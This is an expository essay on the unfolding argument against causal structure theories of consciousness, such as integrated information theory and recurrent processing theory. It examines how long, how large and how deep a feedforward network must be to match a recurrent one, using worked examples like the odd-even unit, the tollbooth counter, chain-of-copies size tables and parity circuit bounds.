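# Size, timing and physical limits on replacing recurrent networks with feedforward ones

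## The unfolding argument and the premise these objections attack

The unfolding argument challenges scientific theories in which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the system does outwardly. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, named these causal structure theories and argued that all of them are either false or beyond scientific test. Their case needs the mathematical premise that a network without loops can do anything a network with loops can do. Critics have answered that such a loop-free replacement would work only for a while, or would be impossibly large, or too slow, or unable to learn, or never quite exact. Judging these objections requires knowing what the premise means and how much of it mathematicians have proved.

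### Networks with and without loops

In a recurrent network, a unit's activity can influence that same unit later, either directly or through other units. The smallest example is a single on/off unit with an input line and a connection back to itself. Suppose the unit flips whenever the input is 1 and stays as it is whenever the input is 0. If the unit is off at first, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 turn it on, leave it on, turn it off, and turn it on again. However many inputs it receives, the unit is on exactly when it has received an odd number of 1s. Whether the unit is on or off is the system's state, meaning everything in the system at a given moment that affects how it responds to later inputs.

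A feedforward network has no loops, so influence runs only from input towards output. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) describe a photodiode with two elements, a detector that switches on in light and an output element that copies the detector. A flash of light turns the output on, but a moment later no trace of the flash remains in the device. Extra layers would preserve the trace for longer, but not indefinitely.

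Two theories of consciousness put great weight on this difference. Proponents of integrated information theory start from features they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and look for physical systems with corresponding features. They test whether a set of units forms a whole by finding the cut that least reduces the units' power to affect one another. If that cut does not reduce it at all, the set is not a whole. The current version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), measures the amount of consciousness by Φ (phi), the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that a whole has within itself. Φ is zero for a feedforward network. Nothing inside the network affects its input layer, and its output layer affects nothing inside the network, so neither layer can belong to a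 whole. Once those two layers are excluded, the same reasoning excludes the next layers in, until none remain.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is closer to the physiology of vision. In this theory, the first sweep of activity through the visual areas is unconscious, and experience begins when signals from higher areas return and interact with neurons that the sweep has already activated. Its supporters point to recordings in which the primary visual cortex showed extra, late activity when people saw a figure, but not when anaesthesia or a second image kept them from seeing it. Lamme's theory requires signals to actually travel back, whereas integrated information theory requires only that they could. The unfolding argument needs only the claim that the two theories share, which is that a feedforward network cannot be conscious.

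### Four premises and a dilemma

The argument concerns input-output functions, that is, the rules linking what goes into a system to what comes out. Its premises, in slightly simplified wording, are these:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system with a given input-output function, there are feedforward systems with the same function, and vice versa.
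3. No experiment that relies on physical measurement can tell apart two systems with identical input-output functions, unless it measures brain activity or other inner workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

In a masking experiment, a second image makes the one before it invisible. The inputs are images and the outputs are button presses. If the experimenter also stimulates the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses, Doerig and colleagues count that as further input. If a feedforward system pressed the same buttons as a human volunteer on every trial, a defender of a causal structure theory may grant that the system could be conscious. Then the theory is false, since it makes consciousness depend on loops that the system lacks. Or the defender may insist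 that the system is unconscious. Then no experiment that the premises permit could support the claim, and the only reason to believe it is the theory itself, so the theory is no longer empirical science.

The replacement can also be only part of a brain. In another of their examples, a surgeon replaces a patient's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that receives the same trains of nerve impulses as the original tissue and sends out the same trains in response. The patient still says "I hear the drizzle of the rain", and the rest of the brain works as before.

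*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness (2025)* mentions practical, methodological and philosophical challenges to the argument. Most of the philosophical ones concern reports and behaviour, so they bear on premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 instead claims that unfolded systems exist, which Doerig and colleagues call "a straightforward mathematical fact". If that holds only within limits, the replacement and the original will behave differently outside them. An experimenter who waited long enough, or timed the answers closely, might then tell the two systems apart without looking inside either.

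These objections threaten only one direction of the premise, the replacement of recurrent networks with feedforward ones. To go from a feedforward network to a recurrent one, Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent device with high Φ and then add layers that undo its effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, while Φ can be as high as one likes. This construction does not require compressing a long past into a loop-free network, so even if every objection about horizons succeeded, there would still be systems with high Φ that behaved just like systems with none. Where the objections work, they protect the claim that consciousness requires loops, but not the claim that the right loops are enough.

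### Two grounds for the second premise

Doerig and colleagues support premise 2 mainly with two universal approximation theorems, one for recurrent networks and one for feedforward networks. They also cite the 2014 paper by Oizumi and colleagues, which gives a direct construction that copies the recurrent network once per time step and sends each copy's activity to the next. They call both "unfolding", although the theorems and the construction prove different things.

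The feedforward theorem is due to Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. In its simplest form it concerns a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output. The network takes a list x of r numbers and computes

f(x) = β₁G(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qG(w_q·x + b_q).

Each of the q hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs (with weights w), adds a constant (b) and applies a "squashing" function G, which rises from 0 to 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Hornik and colleagues proved that for any continuous function, any closed and bounded range of inputs and any margin of error ε above zero, some network of this form stays within ε of the function across the whole range. For functions with jumps, they proved only that errors larger than ε can be confined to inputs whose total probability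 is below ε.

The theorem guarantees only approximate agreement, and only over bounded inputs. Hornik and colleagues did not address how many hidden units a given accuracy requires. For a finite list of n inputs, they showed that a network with at most n hidden units can match the function exactly. Their results apply to functions, which have one correct output for each input, so a system that responds partly at random needs separate treatment.

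The theorem does not involve time. The flipping unit described earlier does not compute a function of r numbers for any fixed r, because its answer depends on every input since it started. To apply the theorem to it, one must first choose a time horizon T, the number of steps over which the two systems have to agree, and then treat the T inputs as a single list that the network receives all at once. With T = 3 there are eight possible lists of 0s and 1s, and a feedforward network with eight hidden units can report exactly whether the number of 1s is odd, but it cannot take a fourth input. The finite horizon is therefore needed even when the network is exact. This approach also leaves open how inputs that arrive one after another come to be present together.

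Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved the companion theorem. They considered any system that moves in discrete steps according to

s(t+1) = g(s(t), u(t)) and y(t) = h(s(t)),

where s is the state, u the input and y the output. A recurrent network of a standard form, they showed, can follow such a system to within any chosen margin for t = 1, …, T, provided that T is finite and that states and inputs stay within a bounded range.

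Their proof shows why T has to be finite. At each step the network's transition misses the true one by a small amount δ, and the next step may magnify the existing error. If each step can double it, the accumulated error after T steps can reach (2ᵀ − 1)δ, or 1,023δ after ten steps. T therefore has to be fixed before δ is chosen, because in general no single δ is small enough for every T. The theorem as stated also allows g to have jumps, but the proof needs an approximation that is close everywhere, which Hornik and colleagues supply only for continuous functions. It is therefore safer to read the theorem as covering continuous g. The restriction to finite time was common. Hanson and Raginsky, in *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets*, describe the same restriction in earlier results on continuous-time recurrent networks, and they lift it for systems that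 are stable in a certain sense.

Schäfer and Zimmermann's theorem matters less for premise 2 than one might expect. It shows that recurrent networks can imitate a very wide class of systems, but not that a feedforward network can replace a recurrent one. Only the 1989 theorem supports that replacement, and the resulting network only approximates the original, over bounded inputs and a horizon fixed in advance. Premise 2 is about systems with the *same* function. Doerig and colleagues also offer a practical illustration, a feedforward program and a recurrent one that both played Atari video games at a superhuman level. They describe such systems as empirically identical "to a close approximation", which is generous, because two programs can earn similar scores while making different moves in many situations.

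Direct unfolding supports the premise better because each copy applies the original network's own rule, so there is no approximation error and the inputs need not be bounded. Its limitation is that the number of copies is finite. Oizumi and colleagues built a small recurrent system with a Φ of 0.76 in the state they display, and a much larger feedforward system with a Φ of zero. The outputs of the two systems match for at least four time steps, over 9⁴ = 6,561 possible inputs.

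He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, have since stated the premise exactly and extended it to noisy networks, where "the same function" means the same probabilities of each output. They proved that for every recurrent network and any chosen horizon, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output law at that horizon and zero integrated information. Their example compares four noisy recurrent units, which have 0.28 bits of integrated information, with a feedforward chain that has none. At the delay after which the two systems respond, setting the input and reading the output can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit can identify the system with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

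The words "at any chosen horizon" limit the result. He and colleagues proved that for every recurrent network and every horizon T, there is a feedforward twin. Premise 2, read literally, mentions no horizon, so it seems to imply that a single twin works for every T. That stronger claim does not follow from the proof, since a twin that works for ten steps may fail at the eleventh.

### Agreement across the two camps

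Proponents of integrated information theory published the equivalence between feedforward and recurrent networks before Doerig and colleagues used it against them. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, wrote that a feedforward network can approximate the input-output behaviour of any network with feedback. They concluded that a feedforward copy of human behaviour would pass for one of us but have no experience. They qualified the equivalence by adding that the computation must fit within a maximal number of time steps and that the copy will generally need many more nodes and connections.

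Albantakis and colleagues go further, stating that a feedforward architecture can implement the behaviour of any "(discrete)" recurrent system, and they attach no time limit. They cite a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes on breaking finite machines into cascades of simpler ones. However, the components of such a cascade may hold states of their own, so the cascade has no loops between components but may have loops inside them. This is different from equivalence to a network with no loops at all, and this difference may explain why they give no time limit.

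Critics of the theory also assume the equivalence. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* starts from the claim that a system with Φ above zero can always be unfolded or decomposed into one with Φ of zero and the same outward behaviour. Tononi and Koch conclude from the equivalence that behaviour is an unreliable guide to consciousness, whereas Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot be tested. So a defender of integrated information theory who attacks premise 2 to escape the dilemma has to narrow a claim that the theory's own developers have made.

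Five limits on the equivalence need examining. A feedforward network of fixed depth retains only a fixed stretch of the past, so a recurrent network that retains more may eventually give a different answer. The replacement may also need too many units to build or to fit inside a skull. Signals take time to cross each layer, and Oizumi and colleagues had to assume that an early step in their feedforward system ran faster than the steps of the original. A brain alters its own connections, so a replacement with fixed connections would have to provide in advance for every course that learning might take. Finally, exact unfolding applies to networks that change in discrete steps, but neurons are noisy and change continuously.

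## How long a feedforward replacement can match a recurrent network

How long a feedforward replacement keeps matching a recurrent network depends on how much of its past the recurrent network carries forward. Direct unfolding shows this clearly because it adds no approximation error that could also cause a mismatch.

### The chain of copies

Let h(t) be the state of a recurrent network after t steps, and x(t) the input it receives at step t. The network updates by a fixed rule F:

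h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)).

The loop is in the first term, since the network's state at one step feeds into its own state at the next. To remove the loop, place k copies of the network in a row and let each copy take the earlier state from its neighbour instead of from itself. If cⱼ(t) is the state of copy j after step t, then

cⱼ(t) = F(cⱼ₋₁(t−1), x(t)).

Every copy receives the current input. Copy 1 has no neighbour before it, so the builder gives it the original network's starting state, h(0), as a constant. The builder also sets every copy to h(0) before the first step, and takes the output from copy k. Activity passes only towards copy k, so the chain is a feedforward network.

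The last copy is exactly right for the first k steps, because copy j holds the correct state at every step t ≤ j. This is true at step 0 because every copy holds h(0). If it is true at one step, it is true at the next, because copy j applies the correct rule to the current input and the correct previous state from copy j−1.

After step k, the feedforward network is no longer guaranteed to match the recurrent one. The last copy's state at step t comes from a calculation that began in copy 1 at step t−k+1, starting from h(0). It is therefore the state that the original network would have reached if it had been in its starting state k steps ago and had received only the last k inputs.

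The on/off unit that flips whenever it receives a 1 tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The table compares this unit with a chain of four copies on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, showing "on" as 1 and "off" as 0.

| Step | Input | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
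| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original has received three 1s by step 5, an odd number, so it is on. Copy 4 reflects only the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, which contain an even number of 1s, so it is off. From then on, the chain is wrong whenever an odd number of 1s has dropped out of its four-step window. If each input is a fair coin toss, that happens half the time, and the chain does no better than guessing.

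The feedforward system that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi built in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* has the same kind of limit. It matches its recurrent original for at least four steps. To give it a memory of x steps, they passed the state of each relevant element down a row of x nodes, one node per step. Elements further along can combine states from different moments, but only from the last x steps. Matching the recurrent network for longer would require longer rows.

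The match also depends on both systems starting together. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* contains the objection that the equivalence holds only when the unfolded system is returned to its initial conditions and then develops under identical circumstances. This is correct for a chain that has run past its horizon. A technician could extend the match by loading the original's current state into every copy at step 5, but the replacement would then depend on a recurrent network still running alongside it. Feeding the last copy's state back to the start of the row would also work but would restore the loop.

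### One network per duration, or one network for all

A feedforward network can match a given discrete-step system for any fixed duration, since the builder can make the chain as long as that duration requires. But there may not be one network that works for every duration, and for the odd-even unit there is none.

Any feedforward network whose units respond only to the signals that reach them has the same fault. If its longest path from input to output takes d steps, an input can influence the output for at most d steps. Suppose one input history is a 1 followed by more than d zeros, and another is all zeros. The odd-even unit ends up on after one history and off after the other, but the feedforward network must give the same output for both because the 1 can no longer affect it. Increasing d only delays the failure.

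A similar argument applies to binocular rivalry, which researchers often use to study consciousness. An experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, say a house and a face, and the viewer sees one and then the other, switching every few seconds. Doerig and colleagues list rivalry among the behaviours that a feedforward network can reproduce. But if the pictures stay the same and no noise enters, a feedforward network's output settles after d steps, because by then everything inside the network reflects the same pictures. A chain of copies would alternate for k steps, and then its output would stay on one picture. Noise or eye movements could keep producing switches, as they may in people, but then the switching would come from a varying input. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) includes a related warning that such approximations become inaccurate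 when the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable.

Several authors claim only that, for each fixed duration, some feedforward network can match a recurrent one. Tononi and Koch limit the claim this way in *Consciousness* with their condition about a maximal time step. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) states that any "finite-time" recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent. It adds that a recurrent network can run for any length of time before its output is read, whereas a feedforward network's architecture fixes the number of operations between input and output.

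This difference also matters for tasks with a single, unchanging input. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier that stops once its confidence passes a threshold, so it answers quickly for many images and runs longer on hard ones. To unfold it, a builder would have to know the longest run any image could require, or impose a cut-off. The horizon therefore has to cover how long a network works on an input as well as how long it stores one.

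### When a fixed size is enough for ever

Some recurrent networks do have a single feedforward replacement that serves for all durations, at least to within a small error. Suppose a unit keeps a running average of inputs between 0 and 1:

h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + 0.1x(t).

If two such units start in different states and then receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9. After 44 steps, less than a hundredth of it remains. The influence of old inputs on present outputs therefore shrinks towards zero, a property called fading memory.

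The chain of copies benefits directly. At any step after k, the last copy and the original have both processed the same last k inputs, and they differ only in the state from which they did so. Let D be the largest possible distance between h(0) and any state the original can reach. If each step shrinks differences by at least a factor λ below 1, the remaining error is at most λᵏD. To keep it below ε, it is enough that

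k ≥ ln(D/ε) / ln(1/λ).

For the running average, D is 1 and λ is 0.9. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes 44 copies, however long the unit runs, and keeping it to 0.0001 takes 88. If the influence of past inputs fades more slowly, with λ = 0.99, an error of at most 0.01 takes 459 copies. These approximation errors may not affect behaviour. If the unit triggers a button press whenever its state exceeds 0.5, the 44-copy chain can produce a different response only when the original's state is within 0.01 of that threshold.

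Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, proved a general version of this result. They call a recurrent network stable if, for every input, one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor λ < 1. They compare it with a feedforward network that uses only the last k inputs and starts each calculation from zero, as the last copy in the chain does when h(0) is zero. In their bound, D becomes L·B/(1−λ), where B is the largest possible input and L measures how strongly an input can move the state. Each input moves the state by at most L·B, and the effects of earlier inputs shrink by λ at every step, so the total is at most L·B·(1 + λ + λ² + …) = L·B/(1−λ). For the running average, L·B and 1−λ are both 0.1, which gives D = 1 again.

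Miller and Hardt conclude that stable models cannot have long-term memory, and that any recurrent network which no feedforward network can approximate must be unstable. "Unstable" is a misleading word in everyday terms, since it also covers networks that hold a memory very steadily. In one standard design, a single unit updates by

h(t) = tanh(w·h(t−1) + x(t)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With w = 0.9, the unit drifts back to zero when input stops. With w = 2, it has two resting states, near 0.96 and −0.96, and stays close to whichever one it is in. A single input of 3 moves it to the upper state, where it remains through any length of silence until a strong negative input moves it down. Small disturbances die away around each resting state, but the gap between the two states never closes. Engineers say that such a unit latches.

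A chain of copies that replaces this latch, starting from the lower state, behaves correctly for k steps after the pulse. Then the pulse leaves the window and the chain drops back to the lower state, even though no input has reset it.

How often a chain goes wrong depends on the inputs as well as the network. A simpler latch switches on at the first 1 and stays on. If its inputs are fair coin tosses, a chain of 20 copies fails only when its whole window contains zeros, about once in a million steps. If 1s are rare, the chain fails nearly all the time. For the odd-even unit, even fair coin tosses make any chain useless beyond its horizon. A replacement can therefore fall short of a mathematical guarantee and still behave almost perfectly on the inputs it receives, so an experimenter may not notice anything at step k+1.

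A feedforward network of fixed size can match a finite-state machine exactly and forever only if the machine is what automata theorists call definite. A machine is definite if, once states that always lead to the same outputs are merged, there is some number k such that any k inputs determine its state, regardless of where it started. A chain of k copies of the machine's update step then matches it exactly. If a machine is not definite, two of its states can stay distinct under the same inputs for any length of time, and every feedforward network will eventually confuse them.

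The test always ends, because a network has a limited number of states to merge. States can be grouped together if every sequence of i inputs brings them to a common state. Each time i increases by one, either some groups merge or merging has stopped for good. With n states there can be at most n−1 mergers, so if the starting state ever stops affecting the current state, it does so within n−1 steps. Hanson and Walker use a two-bit register as an example in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. Each new input becomes the left bit, the old left bit moves to the right, and the old right bit disappears. The last two inputs determine which of the register's four states it is in, so two copies are enough however long it runs. The odd-even unit has only two states, but no input ever brings them together, so a network's size alone does not determine the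 length of its memory.

Miller and Hardt's experiments provide mixed evidence on whether networks need long memories for practical work. They trained recurrent networks on four tasks, found that all of them were unstable, and then retrained them under a constraint that kept them stable. Simple tanh networks performed about equally well with and without the constraint. For long short-term memory networks, which use adjustable gates to control how much of a stored value to keep, the constraint made no difference in modelling Bach chorales and little in labelling the words of airline queries. It made language modelling somewhat worse, raising a standard measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word from 95.7 to 113.2, where lower is better. But Miller and Hardt also report that the unstable networks behaved stably on the data they were given, so the gap is weak evidence that language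 modelling at that scale needed memories that never fade.

A feedforward network that receives only the last few seconds or days of input could not reproduce human behaviour in general, because a person can hear a name once and say it forty years later. But some parts of the brain may need only a short window. In the example of the surgeon who replaces a patient's sound-processing areas, the implant has to match only those areas. Ignoring learning, if their response to a sound depends only on the last few seconds of input, an implant of fixed depth could serve the patient for life with only a small error. The same could be true of the early visual areas, which contain the loops that make seeing conscious according to Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Nobody has shown that these areas satisfy Miller and Hardt's condition, which must hold for every state and input. But if something close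 to it holds, the time limit is weakest as a defence of Lamme's theory, because that theory ties experience to short-lived loops in the senses.

### Machines that match for ever

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, built a replacement that appears to avoid the time limit entirely. Their example is an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after every eighth coin. It has eight internal states, A to H, and moves to the next one each time a coin arrives. Three flip-flops, memory devices that each hold one bit, can store the state because three bits have eight combinations. The tollbooth's function doesn't determine which combination represents which state, and Hanson and Walker chose two different assignments.

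For one circuit they assigned the combinations at random. The three flip-flops then have to consult one another in both directions, and the circuit has a Φ above zero in every state. For the other circuit they chose the combinations so that each flip-flop depends only on itself and on those before it. They did this by repeatedly splitting the states into groups that move together:

1. The first bit separates A, C, E and G from B, D, F and H. Each coin takes every state in one group to the other group, so this bit simply flips.
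2. The second bit splits each of those groups in half. Its next value depends only on the first two bits.
3. The third bit separates the pairs that remain, and may depend on all three.

The result is an ordinary binary counter whose fastest-changing bit comes first. Hanson and Walker give it a Φ of zero in every state. It has the same number of bits as the random circuit, passes through corresponding states, and keeps matching it no matter how many coins arrive.

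The counter can do this because its parts keep their own states. Hanson and Walker describe its first part as "a NOT gate taking input from itself". If a coin counts as a 1 and its absence as a 0, this is the odd-even unit. In their 2019 machines, one part is a gate that copies its own previous value, which holds one bit indefinitely. Hanson and Walker call these designs feedforward because no later part influences an earlier one. But the unfolding argument's feedforward theorem requires a definition on which a unit that influences itself is a loop. No design could avoid this, because a device that stores a bit indefinitely must let its state at one moment help determine its state at the next, which is self-influence. The loop is easier to see inside a flip-flop, which engineers normally build from gates whose outputs feed into each other.

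The example also relies on eight being a power of two. Suppose that every part is an on/off unit that depends only on itself and earlier parts, and that a coin arrives at every step. The first part eventually either stays constant or alternates, so its pattern repeats every one or two steps. Over one full cycle of the earlier parts, the next part keeps its value, flips, or ends at a value that doesn't depend on where it started. Adding it can therefore only double the length of the pattern or leave it unchanged, so all such machines eventually repeat every 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two steps. A tollbooth that opens after every third coin repeats every three steps, so no cascade of on/off parts can run it, however many parts it has.

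Hanson and Walker rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem for their claim that every finite machine has a cascade version. The theorem still holds because it allows parts with more than two states, and a single three-state part can count three coins. But making that part from on/off units requires letting the units influence one another, and a Φ of zero is then no longer guaranteed. Hanson and Walker accept in their 2019 paper that some eight-state computations need feedback in a three-bit system.

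Even the eight-coin counter's score of zero depends on the version of integrated information theory. According to *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023), the simplest conscious system in the theory's current version is a single unit whose next state depends only on its present one. The counter's first part fits that description when coins arrive at every step. The three parts together would still score zero, because Albantakis and colleagues assign zero to any system in which some unit cannot influence some other, even indirectly. They also require an analysis at every level of detail, so treating a flip-flop as an indivisible unit does not determine what its gates would score.

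The tollbooth example shows that a system with loops inside its parts can match a system with loops between its parts. It does not show that a loop-free system can match a recurrent one indefinitely. The example may still be enough for an argument against integrated information theory. Unless the theory assigns both circuits the same value, it predicts that they differ in consciousness even though their behaviour never diverges, so an experimenter could not detect the difference by observing them for longer. The argument is weaker against the general claim that consciousness requires a loop of some kind, since both tollbooths contain loops.

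### Whether a finite match is enough

Defenders of the unfolding argument can answer the time limit by pointing out that every experiment ends. Doerig and colleagues treat any behavioural experiment as an input-output function, and a feedforward network only has to match that function until the last trial. The same reasoning applies to a lifetime. Eighty years contain about 2.5 trillion milliseconds, so if a brain moved in millisecond steps, a chain of 2.5 trillion copies would match it exactly from birth to death. The chain's absurd size is a separate objection from the time limit.

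The horizon has to cover the whole session, not just one trial. A volunteer in a masking experiment hears at the start which button means "seen", and may respond differently on trial 200 because of trial 199. An experimenter can't reset a person between trials as they could a machine. So the chain must either be long enough to include the instructions or start from a state in which the volunteer has already heard them.

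With a long enough chain, the dilemma applies for as long as the experiment lasts. If the experimenter proposes a longer session, the critic can propose a longer chain. This would be unfair if they were discussing a particular machine, because a finished chain has a fixed length and anyone can expose it by waiting. But a researcher who does not know how a system is built cannot assume any particular length. If the system's current output depends on an input n steps ago, the researcher can rule out every loop-free network whose longest path is shorter than n steps. More observation raises that minimum, but no finite amount rules out all loop-free networks. To do that from behaviour, the researcher would need independent grounds for thinking that the system could not be deeper than some limit, such as one set by the space available for it.

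The reply is that a feedforward network that matches a recurrent one only for a limited time does not compute the same function. The ordinary notion of behavioural likeness supports this. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) quotes Ned Block's description of two systems that are "exactly alike in their actual and potential behavior", including what they would have done if their stimuli had differed. A chain of copies gives the right response to every possible sequence of up to k inputs, including those that nobody ever presents, and fails only on longer sequences. But the original's responses to those longer sequences are part of its potential behaviour, so the two systems are not exactly alike in Block's sense. Read strictly, premise 2 of the unfolding argument is therefore false for any network that latches or counts.

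How much this damages the argument depends on how the replacement fails. Suppose that at noon a surgeon replaces a person's brain with a chain whose horizon is one hour, and starts every copy in the state the brain was in at noon. Until one o'clock the chain behaves exactly as the person would have. At two o'clock it behaves like someone who went straight from the state at noon to the events after one. It answers questions about childhood and the last hour as usual, but nothing that happened between noon and one affects its behaviour. A friend would soon notice the gap, but an experimenter who shows a picture and asks "Do you see it?" might not, because the answer depends on the last few seconds and on habits and knowledge in place by noon.

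The chain has lost its memory of what happened between noon and one. Few people would conclude from the same loss that a patient with amnesia had stopped seeing. A defender of causal structure theories could correctly point out that the chain now behaves differently from the original network, but this difference concerns only the missing hour, and the defender needs evidence about whether the chain is having an experience at two. The time limit therefore lets us tell the two systems apart without giving us a reason to think the chain is unconscious.

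If the horizon is longer than the person's life, the two systems differ only in what they would have done had the person lived longer. A defender of integrated information theory can consistently hold that such unused capacities matter, since according to the theory even connections that carry no signal can contribute to experience. But no experiment on the living person could reveal this difference, and Doerig and colleagues' original complaint was about differences that no experiment could reveal.

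## How large the replacement has to be

Both sides of the dispute accept that a loop-free replacement is usually larger than the recurrent network it replaces. How much larger depends on the method of removing the loops. A chain of copies of the network grows by the same amount for each extra time step over which it must match the original. A lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input history, at least doubles with each extra step. The objection that the replacement would be impossibly large applies to the table after relatively few steps, but whether it applies to the chain depends on how long the match has to last.

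### Growth with duration

If the original has n units and the match must last T steps, the chain has n × T units. The number of connections also grows linearly with T, because each connection from unit A to unit B in the original becomes a connection from A in one copy to B in the next.

Suppose a brain has 86 billion neurons, weighs 1.4 kilograms and changes state once per millisecond. The table gives the size of a chain of copies made of ordinary brain tissue, excluding the wiring that would carry the current input to each copy.

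| Duration of the match | Copies | Neurons | Mass | Side of a cube of that mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 300 | 26 trillion | 420 kg | 0.75 m |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 tonnes | 17 m |
| 80 years | 2.5 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 billion tonnes | 1.5 km |

The lifetime chain would be only the size of a mountain, but nobody will build it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the chain would draw about 50 trillion watts, more than twice the rate at which humanity now uses energy.

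A lookup table, by contrast, grows exponentially with the length of the input history. If the input can take m values at each step, the table needs mᵀ entries to cover every history of length T. With a single on/off input line, that means two entries for one step, four for two steps and eight for three. At one step per millisecond, the table has more entries after 266 milliseconds than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ after 300 milliseconds. Real senses have far more input lines. Each optic nerve contains about a million fibres, so if each fibre can be active or silent, a table for one millisecond of input from one eye would need 2 to the power of a million entries, a number with 301,030 digits.

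Any loop-free network, not just the chain, must grow to hold an input for longer, because it loses the input once the signal has passed through its longest path. If each neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a loop-free brain with all 86 billion neurons in single file could hold one bit for about two years and nine months, and it would have no neurons left for anything else. A loop-free replacement with only as many units as a brain has neurons therefore cannot behave like a fifty-year-old who remembers a childhood address. Slower units would extend this limit but not remove it.

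### Whether 300 milliseconds needs astronomical resources

Adam Safron makes a much stronger claim in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*. He suggests that unrolling a network the size of the human brain may take "supra-astronomical resources" even for a few hundred milliseconds. He chose that period because activity takes that long to play out in the global workspace, a brain-wide network that some theorists think makes information available for report, memory and action. He adds that a device that could model even one moment of experience might not fit in the observable universe.

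Safron gives no calculation, and the only construction he names is unrolling, or unfolding, which normally means the chain of copies. His claim is far wrong for the chain, since 300 copies of a brain weigh about as much as a horse. A more detailed model would weigh more, but each refinement only multiplies the total. If the state changed every microsecond, and capturing one neuron's behaviour took a thousand units, each as heavy as a neuron, the chain for 300 milliseconds would weigh 420,000 tonnes and fill a cube 75 metres on a side.

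His claim does hold for a lookup table, and he may have had something like one in mind. Hornik and colleagues' exact result for finite lists could also suggest such sizes, since it allows one hidden unit per item, or up to 2³⁰⁰ units for 300 on/off inputs. But that many units are enough for any function of those inputs, and a particular function may need far fewer.

### What a small number of layers costs

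The chain has at least one layer for every step. A replacement with far fewer layers may need more units, in some cases exponentially more.

The clearest example is the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If a circuit has only AND and OR gates, each taking any number of inputs, and every input to the circuit is also available in negated form, the number of gates needed for 300 inputs depends heavily on how many levels the circuit has.

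| Levels | Gates | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁹⁰ | One AND gate for each list with an odd number of 1s |
| 3 | about 1.2 million | Twenty blocks of fifteen inputs |
| 18 | 897 | Combining results in pairs |

No two-level circuit can do better than the one in the table. Take a circuit in which AND gates feed a single OR gate. If an AND gate left out one of the inputs, flipping that input would change the correct answer but not the gate's output. Each AND gate must therefore check all 300 inputs, so it recognises only one list, and there are 2²⁹⁹ lists to recognise. The same is true if AND and OR are swapped. The 18-level circuit avoids this by combining inputs in pairs. It uses three gates to work out whether a pair contains an odd number of 1s, then treats the results as new inputs. After nine rounds and 299 combinations, one result is left.

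For any fixed number of levels, the number of gates eventually grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. The encyclopedia article *TC (complexity)* credits this result to papers by Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) and Håstad (1989). The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

However, the theorem is about AND and OR gates, and the units in most model neural networks are more powerful because they add up weighted inputs and can switch on when the sum passes a threshold. With threshold units, the odd-even function needs only one hidden layer of 300 units. Hidden unit 1 switches on if at least one input is 1, hidden unit 2 if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the activity of the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts that of the even-numbered ones. If three inputs are 1, the first three hidden units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four inputs are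 1, the output is 0. So the best-known example of exponential growth does not apply to the kind of network that the unfolding argument is about.

Much less is known about the limits of threshold units. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* that some very hard functions of n inputs need roughly n²·⁵ gates in a two-layer threshold circuit, or around 1.6 million gates for 300 inputs. The best earlier bounds were below n², and the new bound is still far from exponential.

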